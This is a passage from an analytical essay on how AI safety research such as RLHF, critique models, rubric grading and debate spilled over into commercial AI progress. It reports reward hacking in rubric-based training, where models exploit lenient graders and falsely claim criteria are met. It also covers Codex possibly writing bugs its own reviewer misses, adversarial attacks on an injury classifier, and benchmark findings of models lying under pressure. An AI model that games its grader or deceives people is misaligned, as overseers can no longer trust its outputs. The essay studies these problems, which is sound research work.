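The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight, 5.3. The dangerous answer gets 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and the better one gets 5.0/5.3, or 0.94. Training compares each reward with those of other answers to the same question, as DeepSeek did for R1. If the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the better answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and the dangerous one about −1.1. The model being trained receives only these numbers and doesn't see the criticism.

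Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This raised scores, compared with using a grader that had no rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test graded with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the test. The science test has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy.

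In a separate HealthBench experiment, a model trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9%, and one trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. When the model writing the rubrics had no reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. People therefore no longer needed to write the criteria, but the rubrics were still better when a person or a stronger model had supplied a good answer.

Generative reward models are closer to the original critics because they write a critique before giving a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes that these critiques can explain a score and suggest improvements. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) had earlier added model-written critiques to a reward model's training data. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved a small reward model's results on all five measures, but critiques from a weak model lowered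 three of them. DeepSeek-GRM, the model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes its own principles and critiques several times and combines the results by voting. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses human-written critiques to train the grader.

### How strong the evidence of descent is

CriticGPT certainly descends from the 2022 work. McAleese and colleagues wrote that they were following Saunders and colleagues, whom they called their closest predecessor, and Jan Leike worked on both projects. Good evidence also links CriticGPT to a commercial product. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI staff write that CriticGPT shaped their methods for the code reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent, but was not itself suitable for practical use. Maja Trębacz was a lead author of both this paper and the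 CriticGPT paper.

The case that this work influenced Constitutional AI is weaker. Bai and colleagues described the methods of Saunders and colleagues and two other groups as "very similar" to their own first stage. They also thanked Paul Christiano for discussions and Trębacz for comments on a draft. This is consistent with influence, but also with several groups trying an obvious idea once models were good enough. Anthropic's method was also a safety project, and its first stated motive was to have AI supervise AI, so it belongs to the same tradition whether or not it borrowed the critique step.

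Rubric graders look more like a parallel invention. Gunjal and colleagues cite HealthBench, other research on model judges and OpenAI's work on grading reasoning steps, but not Saunders and colleagues, CriticGPT or Constitutional AI. They present rubrics as a way to extend answer-key rewards to harder subjects. Teachers used marking schemes long before language models existed. Safety researchers did have a similar idea early, since DeepMind published Sparrow's separate rules in 2022, but that doesn't show that Scale AI got the idea from them. Generative reward models have one small personal link to the earlier critique research. Saunders and colleagues thanked Jon Ander Campos for discussions, and he later co-authored the 2024 paper on synthetic critiques.

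### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

An automated grader doesn't tire, but a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had also worked. They trained models against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models grade the same answers.

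Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, wrongly gave credit in 10% of its judgements on medical answers and 20% on science answers. The strong grader did so in about 5% in both subjects. The researchers then looked only at criteria for which the model being trained had just begun to get credit. With the weak grader, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

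Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient grader might give credit for showing the steps to 780 even though the answer never gives the safer dose. That would raise the dangerous answer's reward from 0.38 to 0.51 and cut the training pressure against it by more than half.

A better grader does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct, which is an awkward result for a method related to work on truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding answers for including things,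 which encourages long answers with many claims, but their evidence is only correlational.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric when the requested explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases. When every answer gets the same mark, the training algorithm can no longer use the rubric to favour one over another.

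Researchers are trying several remedies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds known biases into a grader so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random during training, which makes any one rubric harder to game. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

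### Critics that still help people

The code reviewer in Codex is the strongest evidence that critics are still used for oversight. It can read a whole codebase and run the code. By late 2025 it was checking every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Developers at OpenAI decide what to do with its comments, and they change their code in response to about 53% of them.

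Trębacz and colleagues found that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore wanted each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 34 minutes on average. One with a 30% chance loses 6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. In training, however, OpenAI prefers graders that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. It therefore treats reviewing code for people as a separate task, which is some evidence that automated grading has not made critics that help people redundant.

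Deciding whether a comment is right can still be hard. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) recalled several times when she thought the reviewer was wrong about her code and found after an hour's work that it was right. She also said that some developers had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, though a clean review does not guarantee that the code is correct.

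The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may learn to write bugs that its own reviews miss. OpenAI looks for this by comparing how often developers change code after a review comment. They made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written code, which the company takes as a sign that the reviewer still works. But when OpenAI gave the reviewer less time to think, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on people's.

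## How much the projects sped up AI

ChatGPT came partly from RLHF and WebGPT, but its ancestry does not reveal how much later such a product would have arrived without them. Estimating that takes three numbers, which a simple formula can combine:

speed-up = L × s × (1 − c).

L is the number of months by which a project brought a method forward. In each of those months, the method increases the pace of AI progress by a fraction s of the normal pace. Later progress would have made up a fraction c of the gain anyway.

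Suppose a method makes AI progress 10% faster, which would be a lot for a single technique. Also suppose the field would later have made up half of the gain. If other researchers would have found the method three months later, the speed-up is 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 months, or between four and five days. If they would have needed two years, the speed-up is 24 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

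How much a project sped up AI is hard to measure. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes measuring a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would raise a benchmark score by the same amount. The gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters, which suggests an enormous gain, but RLHF at first made the models worse at some academic tests. Benchmarks also don't measure the investment that a better product attracts, which was the main subject of dispute over RLHF.

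### Christiano's case that the effect was small

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, but he expected safety researchers to contribute little to general progress because they are a small fraction of the people in AI and are not trying to speed it up. He also thought that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that cruder fixes could close much of the remaining gap. In his view, RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have had strong reasons to develop it themselves.

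Christiano also argued that holding back a useful technique would make later progress more abrupt, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in a hurry when they noticed their mistake. Safety researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Christiano thought it would be much better for the first transformative AI systems to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer spending only $1 billion could still scale up very quickly.

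He also valued time later in AI development more than time early on, because he expected most useful safety research to happen once people could study systems that were close to being dangerous. Slowing AI early but having it speed up later could therefore be a bad trade, even if powerful AI arrived slightly later overall.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

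### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka, who had criticised WebGPT the previous August, replied that ChatGPT alone was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he thought gave developers much finer control over a chatbot, including whether it said controversial things. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. The only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, he wrote, was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

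Christiano found the $10 billion implausible. GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and decisions at Google and Microsoft had all affected investment too, and crediting each of them on this scale would explain far more variation in investment than there was. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each is responsible for all of it. In Christiano's view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not realised how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, and that GPT-4 would probably have made people aware of the progress anyway.

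Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought this might vary by about half depending on the year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. The part that depended on products was therefore $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that.

This removed much of the disagreement, because Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total. He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment, defined this broadly, by 2–5%. He thought this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress rose in proportion to spending, one year at 2–5% would give 7–18 days, so he was assuming diminishing returns to extra spending.

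Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks overall. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF's contribution to it. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be a speedup of at least 4–8 weeks. If Christiano was right that imitation would have worked about as well, RLHF contributed almost nothing to the speedup.

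Christiano did think there was a stronger case against safety researchers' involvement in training language models than against their work on RLHF. He also admitted that most of the methods RLHF was meant to prepare for had not worked well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and decomposition to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

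### How quickly rivals built chatbots

DeepMind had published two RLHF systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, before ChatGPT came out, so Habryka was wrong that only OpenAI and Anthropic had such systems. In his critical history *What just happened?* (2026), former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo says that Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, but held it back. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, a rival could probably have released something similar within months.

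But these rivals were not independent of OpenAI. Habryka had asked for examples of RLHF teams without close links to Christiano, and DeepMind's does not qualify, because Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Ngo argues that Irving also persuaded DeepMind to take large language models seriously, and started work on Gopher with a colleague in 2020. Anthropic had even closer links to OpenAI. Many safety researchers said that someone else would build such systems if they didn't, but Ngo points out that this would most likely have been another group of safety researchers.

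The three-month and two-year examples could therefore describe the same method. Suppose three teams of safety researchers are working on it, the second is three months behind the first, and nobody else would develop it until two years after the first. The method would arrive three months later without the leading team and two years later without all three. Each team can truthfully claim to have made little difference, although together they made a large one.

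Outsiders may have been closer than two years behind, since the teams behind LaMDA, FLAN and T0 had already taught models to hold conversations or follow instructions without RLHF. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He also argued that, even without the earlier RLHF work, Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and made something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

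### Would imitation have been enough?

An early test came in February 2023, when Bing Chat's alter ego, Sydney, became notorious for aggressive and erratic replies. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and cited a guess by the blogger Gwern that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, two models trained without RLHF, did not. Some users had also planted web pages for Bing Chat to find.

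A third commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which would reconcile much of the evidence. Christiano had relied on comparisons of ordinary performance, in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than its predecessor. But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst replies. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but Ngo quotes him as concluding after Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

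Later models have not settled the matter. Llama 3 shows that a competitive model can use DPO instead of reinforcement learning. But DPO grew out of RLHF, so it is a poor guide to what developers would have done if nobody had invented RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, reports that reinforcement learning still does better than simpler alternatives, although it needs far more infrastructure and its advantage is hard to quantify.

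Without RLHF, companies would probably still have had chatbots in 2023, but they would have been less dependable, and the largest companies might have released them later. Christiano was therefore probably right that chatbots did not depend on RLHF, and Habryka was probably right that RLHF mattered commercially.

### The investment boom and the overhang

Investment in AI rose enormously after ChatGPT. Ngo cites figures showing that it accounted for 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital spending had overtaken global investment in oil and gas production. It is unclear how much of this investment ChatGPT caused, because models also kept improving. Christiano believed that GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have had the same effect on investors. If so, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by only three and a half months, the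 time between the two releases.

Even then, the speed-up depends on how much the boom accelerated progress. If it made progress 10% faster, starting it three and a half months early saved about a week and a half, before allowing for any catching up, which is within Christiano's range. If it made progress 50% faster, the early start saved between seven and eight weeks, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. So it is possible to accept Christiano's view of GPT-4 and still get a figure near Habryka's.

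Christiano's overhang argument was right that a gap between models' abilities and people's beliefs about them could end in a sudden rush of money, since ChatGPT set one off. But the argument also depends on progress slowing later if people use up the easy gains now. Ngo objects that most work takes time, so starting earlier lets people get further, and that early progress compounds. He accuses the argument's defenders of assuming that whatever limits progress will always be something safety researchers have not yet decided to speed up.

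The supply of chips was the most plausible limit, because factories take years to build. But the boom has brought in huge sums to expand computing capacity. Several safety researchers (including Christiano, according to Ngo) also take seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve its own software so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. If that happens, using up spare hardware early will not have prevented a sudden acceleration.

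Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that RLHF had been the right first step but that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who had once found those arguments extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay to language models would have made later progress much faster, even with four more years of chip improvements. Christiano had expected overhang effects to cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back. The evidence since 2023 suggests that they would have cancelled less than he expected, though nobody can observe how AI would have developed if RLHF had been held back.

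### Safety research's share of progress

Christiano's most general premise was that there are too few safety researchers to speed up AI very much. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (May 2023) explains why their small number may be misleading. Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others. The aim is to unlock a safe form of superintelligent AI before an unsafe one, so a project's effect depends on which discoveries it brings closer.

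Steiner roughly estimated that 300,000 people worked on AI and 300 worked on alignment. If everyone contributed equally, a year of work by all the alignment researchers would bring AI forward by about nine hours. But robustness research, which tries to make models cope with unusual inputs, is a much smaller field. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, and most of that work was not aimed at very advanced AI. Steiner guessed that the effective number of competitors was about 10.

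That guess has little data behind it. Still, RLHF is a good example of the problem, because Christiano worked on it before profit-seeking researchers did. The average effect of safety researchers is weak evidence about the effect of the few who picked a technique that the whole industry later wanted. Steiner worried more about work that makes entirely new capabilities possible than about safety work that makes existing products 5% better.

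Researchers have proposed ways to measure such effects directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers test whether their methods also improve general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposes that researchers who create new safety tests report how closely scores on them correlate with those capabilities. Neither measurement would capture an investment boom like the one that followed ChatGPT.

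Recent figures for safety research as a whole measure only the resources it uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If safety work at every laboratory used the same share and advanced capabilities as much per unit of compute as other research, a year of it would bring AI forward by about three weeks. But the labels don't measure how much safety work advances capabilities, and a single technique like RLHF could contribute so much that the average would be meaningless.

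### Numbers the record cannot supply

Nobody can separate RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success from that of the free chat interface. Rivals could read OpenAI's papers and hire its staff, and nobody knows how long the industry would have taken without either. It is also impossible to observe what investors would have done if GPT-4 had been the first model to surprise them. Ngo blames safety researchers for much of the acceleration, but he does not think people can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals, and he does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He mainly objects that researchers used arguments this hard to check to justify what they already wanted to do.

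The safety benefits are just as uncertain. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging RLHF by how much it sped up AI relative to how much it improved the chances of alignment. But according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the second quantity in that ratio is unknown.

The benefits and harms can still be judged by the same standard. If companies would have developed RLHF three months later, safety researchers gained only a three-month head start by developing it first. A commenter on Ngo's history called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count an action's benefits as counterfactual but not its harms. Christiano admitted that debate and decomposition needed much larger models, which also suggests that safety researchers could not fully use whatever head start they had.

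## Which features of a project predicted its spillovers

If researchers could tell in advance which safety projects would speed up AI development, they could think harder before starting or publishing them. The table lists seven lines of work whose methods resemble something in today's products, with the time from each one's main publication to the first product with a plausible link to it.

| Work | Stated purpose | Commercial use foreseen? | What reached products | Time | Evidence |
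|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for summaries (2020) | Learn from human judgement, as groundwork for debate and amplification | Partly | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | 2 years for the full method | Very strong |
| WebGPT (2021) | Truthful answers that people can check | Yes | ChatGPT and its browser | 1 year | Strong |
| GopherCite and Sparrow (2022) | Answers backed by evidence, safer chat | Undecided for Sparrow | Some influence on ChatGPT's browser | 1 year | Good for GopherCite, none for Sparrow |
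| RAG (2020) | More knowledge, easier to update | Yes | Answer engines | 3 years | Strong for the general idea |
| Factored cognition (2018) | Split hard questions into checkable parts | Yes, by 2022 | Elicit | 4 years | Strong for Elicit, weak elsewhere |
| Process supervision (2022–23) | Reward sound reasoning | Hoped for wide adoption | Staff and know-how for o1 | 1–2 years | Strong for staff, weak for the method |
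| Critique models (2022) | Help people find flaws | Yes, by 2024 | Code reviewer in Codex | 3 years | Good |

This sample is biased because each project was chosen for resembling a successful product. A feature that all seven share may be just as common among projects that led to nothing, so we need to look at some of those too.

### Safety projects that did not spread

Debate, the 2018 proposal in which two models argue before a human judge, has led to no known product. The closest may be Elicit's research agent, in which one model criticises another's answer, but the models don't take opposite sides and no judge chooses between them. Debate had much the same origins as RLHF, the most successful method in the table. It came from OpenAI, and Christiano worked on both.

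Redwood Research, a non-profit, tried to build a story-writing system that never describes an injury. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write the next one. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to hurt a character, and the system rejected any sentence that scored above a very low threshold. The injuries represented catastrophes that an advanced AI system must not cause even once.

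Contractors attacked the classifier by writing descriptions of injuries that it missed, and the team retrained it on those examples. A tool helped the contractors by highlighting the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggesting replacements. With this tool, they took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the retrained one. Filtering hardly affected story quality. Readers preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

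On ordinary stories, however, the retraining made no measurable difference, since both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of its goal. A customer would have seen little benefit and some extra cost, because the system discarded 50–60% of the sentences it drafted.

Companies also filter their chatbots and pay people to attack them, but this is poor evidence that they got the practice from Redwood. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used human attackers to strengthen a filter for offensive speech.

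Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, had been an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team, according to the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022). He was also first author on OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models. The RLHF work led towards ChatGPT and the later project led to no known product, so the lead researcher's ability and motives probably do not explain the difference.

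The third comparison case is the set of standards and institutions proposed in *Truthful AI*. Evans and colleagues considered decentralised bodies for judging truthfulness, modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, because these would be harder for one group to capture. No such body is known to exist. Journalists and start-ups audit answer engines, but they cannot certify a product before its release or penalise it afterwards.

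The same paper's technical suggestions, such as retrieval and training on human judgements, are now routine. A company can adopt these techniques on its own and profit from them, whereas a certification scheme needs governments or competitors to agree.

Companies keep many of their methods secret, so any of these three projects may have had some undocumented influence. Any such influence was probably small compared with RLHF's.

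### Four likely warning signs

Improving performance on tasks that people already cared about was the best predictor of spillovers. RLHF, browsing and retrieval all did this, whereas Redwood's retraining did not make the stories any better. The debate paper's only experiment helped an image classifier that saw just six pixels, a limit that real products do not have.

But better performance did not guarantee that a method would spread. OpenAI claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, yet developers seem to have favored rewards for final answers, which are far cheaper. A forecast should therefore compare a method with its cheapest alternative as well as with doing nothing.

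A method's generality is a poor predictor of its spillovers. Debate is at least as general as RLHF, since models can argue about anything a judge can follow. But RLHF already worked on GPT-2 for simple matters of style, while debate needed much larger models. A more useful question in 2018 would have been whether each method would work with the models of the next year or two.

Being inside a company with products helped a project spill over, with several exceptions. Google owned DeepMind but did not release Sparrow. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models when it published its work on debate in 2018 or its first RLHF experiments on language in 2019. By the time RLHF worked well, though, OpenAI had customers who could use it. Ought and Redwood had no comparable business, and neither had much visible effect on general AI products.

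Whether a project published its code and data did not predict its spillovers. OpenAI released human judgements from its summarization project, WebGPT and its study of process supervision, which must have made the work easier for others to copy. But in the best-documented cases, OpenAI's own staff brought the methods into products. Ought published its programming library, ICE, but few people used it. Redwood also put its filtered story-writer online for anyone to try. Publication may affect which companies benefit from a useful method more than whether any company does.

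### Output-driven and method-driven research

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton distinguished method-driven from output-driven research. In method-driven research, a team starts with a technique, such as splitting up tasks, and picks a goal that will test it. In output-driven research, it starts with a system worth having and uses whatever techniques work. Many projects mix the two, because researchers choose a goal to test a method and then pursue that goal by any means available. Hilton put Redwood's project on the method-driven side and proposed truthful language models as a more output-driven goal.

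Hilton thought output-driven work was more likely to inspire related work by others and to benefit society directly. He thought method-driven work was less likely to duplicate something that would happen anyway, and less likely to be "pulled in unwanted directions". In effect, he predicted that output-driven projects would have larger spillovers. He also thought it plausible that method-driven projects were more valuable at the time, and he wanted the field to pursue both.

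WebGPT, debate and Redwood's project all fit the forecast. RLHF, which had the largest spillover, fits it poorly because it began as groundwork for harder methods. A label predicts very little if people can change it once they know how a project turned out, which is the problem with calling RLHF partly output-driven on the grounds that OpenAI also wanted better performance from the start.

### What "Safetywashing" measured

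In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones, a warning sign that researchers can measure. If they are, a company can train a larger model, report a higher "safety" score and present ordinary progress as safety progress.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the tests that best spread the models out. Each model's capabilities score is

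score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where zⱼ is the model's rescaled result on test j and wⱼ is that test's weight. If there were only two tests and they were positively correlated, both weights would be about 0.71. A model that was one standard deviation above average on the first test and half a standard deviation above on the second would then score 1.06. With the real tests, this one number captured 71% of the variation among the chat models.

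The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety measure, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking (Spearman's correlation). Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. If two rankings of five models differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours, the correlation would be 90%.

| Safety measure (higher is safer) | Correlation with capabilities |
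|---|---|
| QuALITY, questions about long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 89% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81% |
| MT-Bench, based on human preferences | 79% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science, used to study scalable oversight | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 62% |
| Calibration, measured by RMS error | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

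The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was about as good a test of general ability as they were. Most of the safety projects that spread aimed at human preference, truthfulness or scalable oversight, which are all near the top of the table. One would expect this if companies were already improving these qualities for their own reasons.

However, the correlations describe tests rather than research methods. Researchers have used QuALITY to study debate, a research method that has not spread. These experiments examine how much a judge who has not read the text can learn from models that have, and a model's own score on the questions does not measure that.

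The correlations can also change over time. In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, and a forecaster who calculated the correlation then might have concluded that scaling up would not make models more truthful. The 2024 result points the other way. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models.

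One reader of that post objected that newer models have both more ability and more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models that had received special safety training. An author agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a first step in finding which safety problems will persist as models grow. He thought the method worked best when all the models had similar training.

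Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. If every model scores between 70% and 71% on a safety test, their ranking may match their ranking by ability perfectly, but the improvement would be too small for any company to advertise. The author largely accepted this.

Newer studies also find that the link between safety scores and general ability depends on the safety measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics and bias tests correlated more strongly with general ability than with scores on other tests of the same quality. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour were also closely linked to ability, but more capable models did worse. The seven safety categories did not include truthfulness, so the study does not confirm or contradict the 81%.

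Desai and colleagues also found that two tests ranked models more similarly if an AI model graded the answers in both. This mattered more than whether the tests were meant to measure the same quality. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore reflect the format of the tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

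### Honesty instead of truthfulness

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, and Thomas Woodside had already recommended in 2022 that researchers work on honesty rather than truthfulness. They argued that truthfulness usually combines accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty, and that improving accuracy means improving general capabilities. Hendrycks calls such side effects capabilities externalities, after the economists' term for effects on third parties.

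*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, published in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, makes the same argument about human feedback. Hendrycks and his co-author warned that training on people's preferences in tasks such as summarization and writing code could make models more generally intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". They also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems, saying that others would advance them anyway and safety researchers could use the results.

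Later evidence suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models neutral factual questions several times and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement, and counted an answer that contradicted the belief as a lie. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%).

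Hendrycks also co-wrote this study, so some of the best support for his advice comes from his own group. A model that evades the question also gets a perfect score. Still, the method weakens one of the 2021 arguments for choosing truthfulness, which was that people could not tell what a neural network believed.

Honesty research may also have side effects. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which might help developers get more advanced behaviour from it.

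A stronger objection is that truthfulness has benefits of its own. An honest model with false beliefs will still mislead people, while a truthful one could help them resist propaganda and automated persuasion. Evans and colleagues hoped that truthful systems could detect fraud and act as trusted third parties in deals. These are good reasons to want truthful AI, but companies already have reasons to pay for accuracy, so a safety researcher who wants to avoid spillovers can leave more of that work to them.

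### Which rules survive, and how to test them

Two rules of thumb fit these cases fairly well. A method is likely to spread if it improves existing models in a way that customers notice and is cheaper than rival methods. It is unlikely to spread soon if it needs much better models or an agreement between competitors.

*What's important in AI for epistemics*, an essay on using AI to improve how people form beliefs, recommends working on problems that more computing power will not solve by default. This is sensible advice for finding neglected work, but it would not have prevented the largest spillover, RLHF, which spread because it solved a problem that scale had not solved.

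Even the two surviving rules rest on only ten cases. Six fed general products, at least through their staff. Four did not, counting factored cognition, whose main product was Ought's own. A feature assigned at random to six of the ten would have a 1 in 210 chance of matching this split. But the projects shared people, ideas and employers. If they amount to only three independent cases that fed general products and two that did not, a feature assigned at random to three of those five would have a 1 in 10 chance of matching. Someone who tried five such features would have a 41% chance of finding at least one match.

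*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample of models can produce a misleading correlation. In the first seven models tested, two safety measures seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of all possible groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

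A project could help by writing down its expectations before it starts. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed form for doing this. One question is whether the work helps with general goals such as reasoning, helpfulness or "models accessing the Internet", which would have drawn attention to WebGPT. But the author answers that the work speeds up AI "only in the same way as any comprehensive model of society might", a claim that no later event could prove wrong.

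Measuring safety and general ability side by side, as Redwood did, would also help, but the choice of test matters because academic tests alone would not have shown InstructGPT's appeal to users.

A more testable record would include:

- the change in people's preferences and in general test scores, using the same base model with and without the method
- the probability that a commercial product will use the method by a given date, and what evidence would settle the question
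- which other groups are close to the same method, and how many months behind they seem to be
- the cheapest alternative, and what would make a company choose it instead

Suppose a team gives a 60% chance that a company will sell a product using its method within two years. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The team's penalty is 0.16 if the product appears and 0.36 if it does not, while a 50% forecast receives 0.25 either way. One score is little evidence of a team's judgement. A funder that collected such forecasts from every project it supported, including the ones that came to nothing, could find out which warning signs are predictive without choosing the cases after the outcomes are known.
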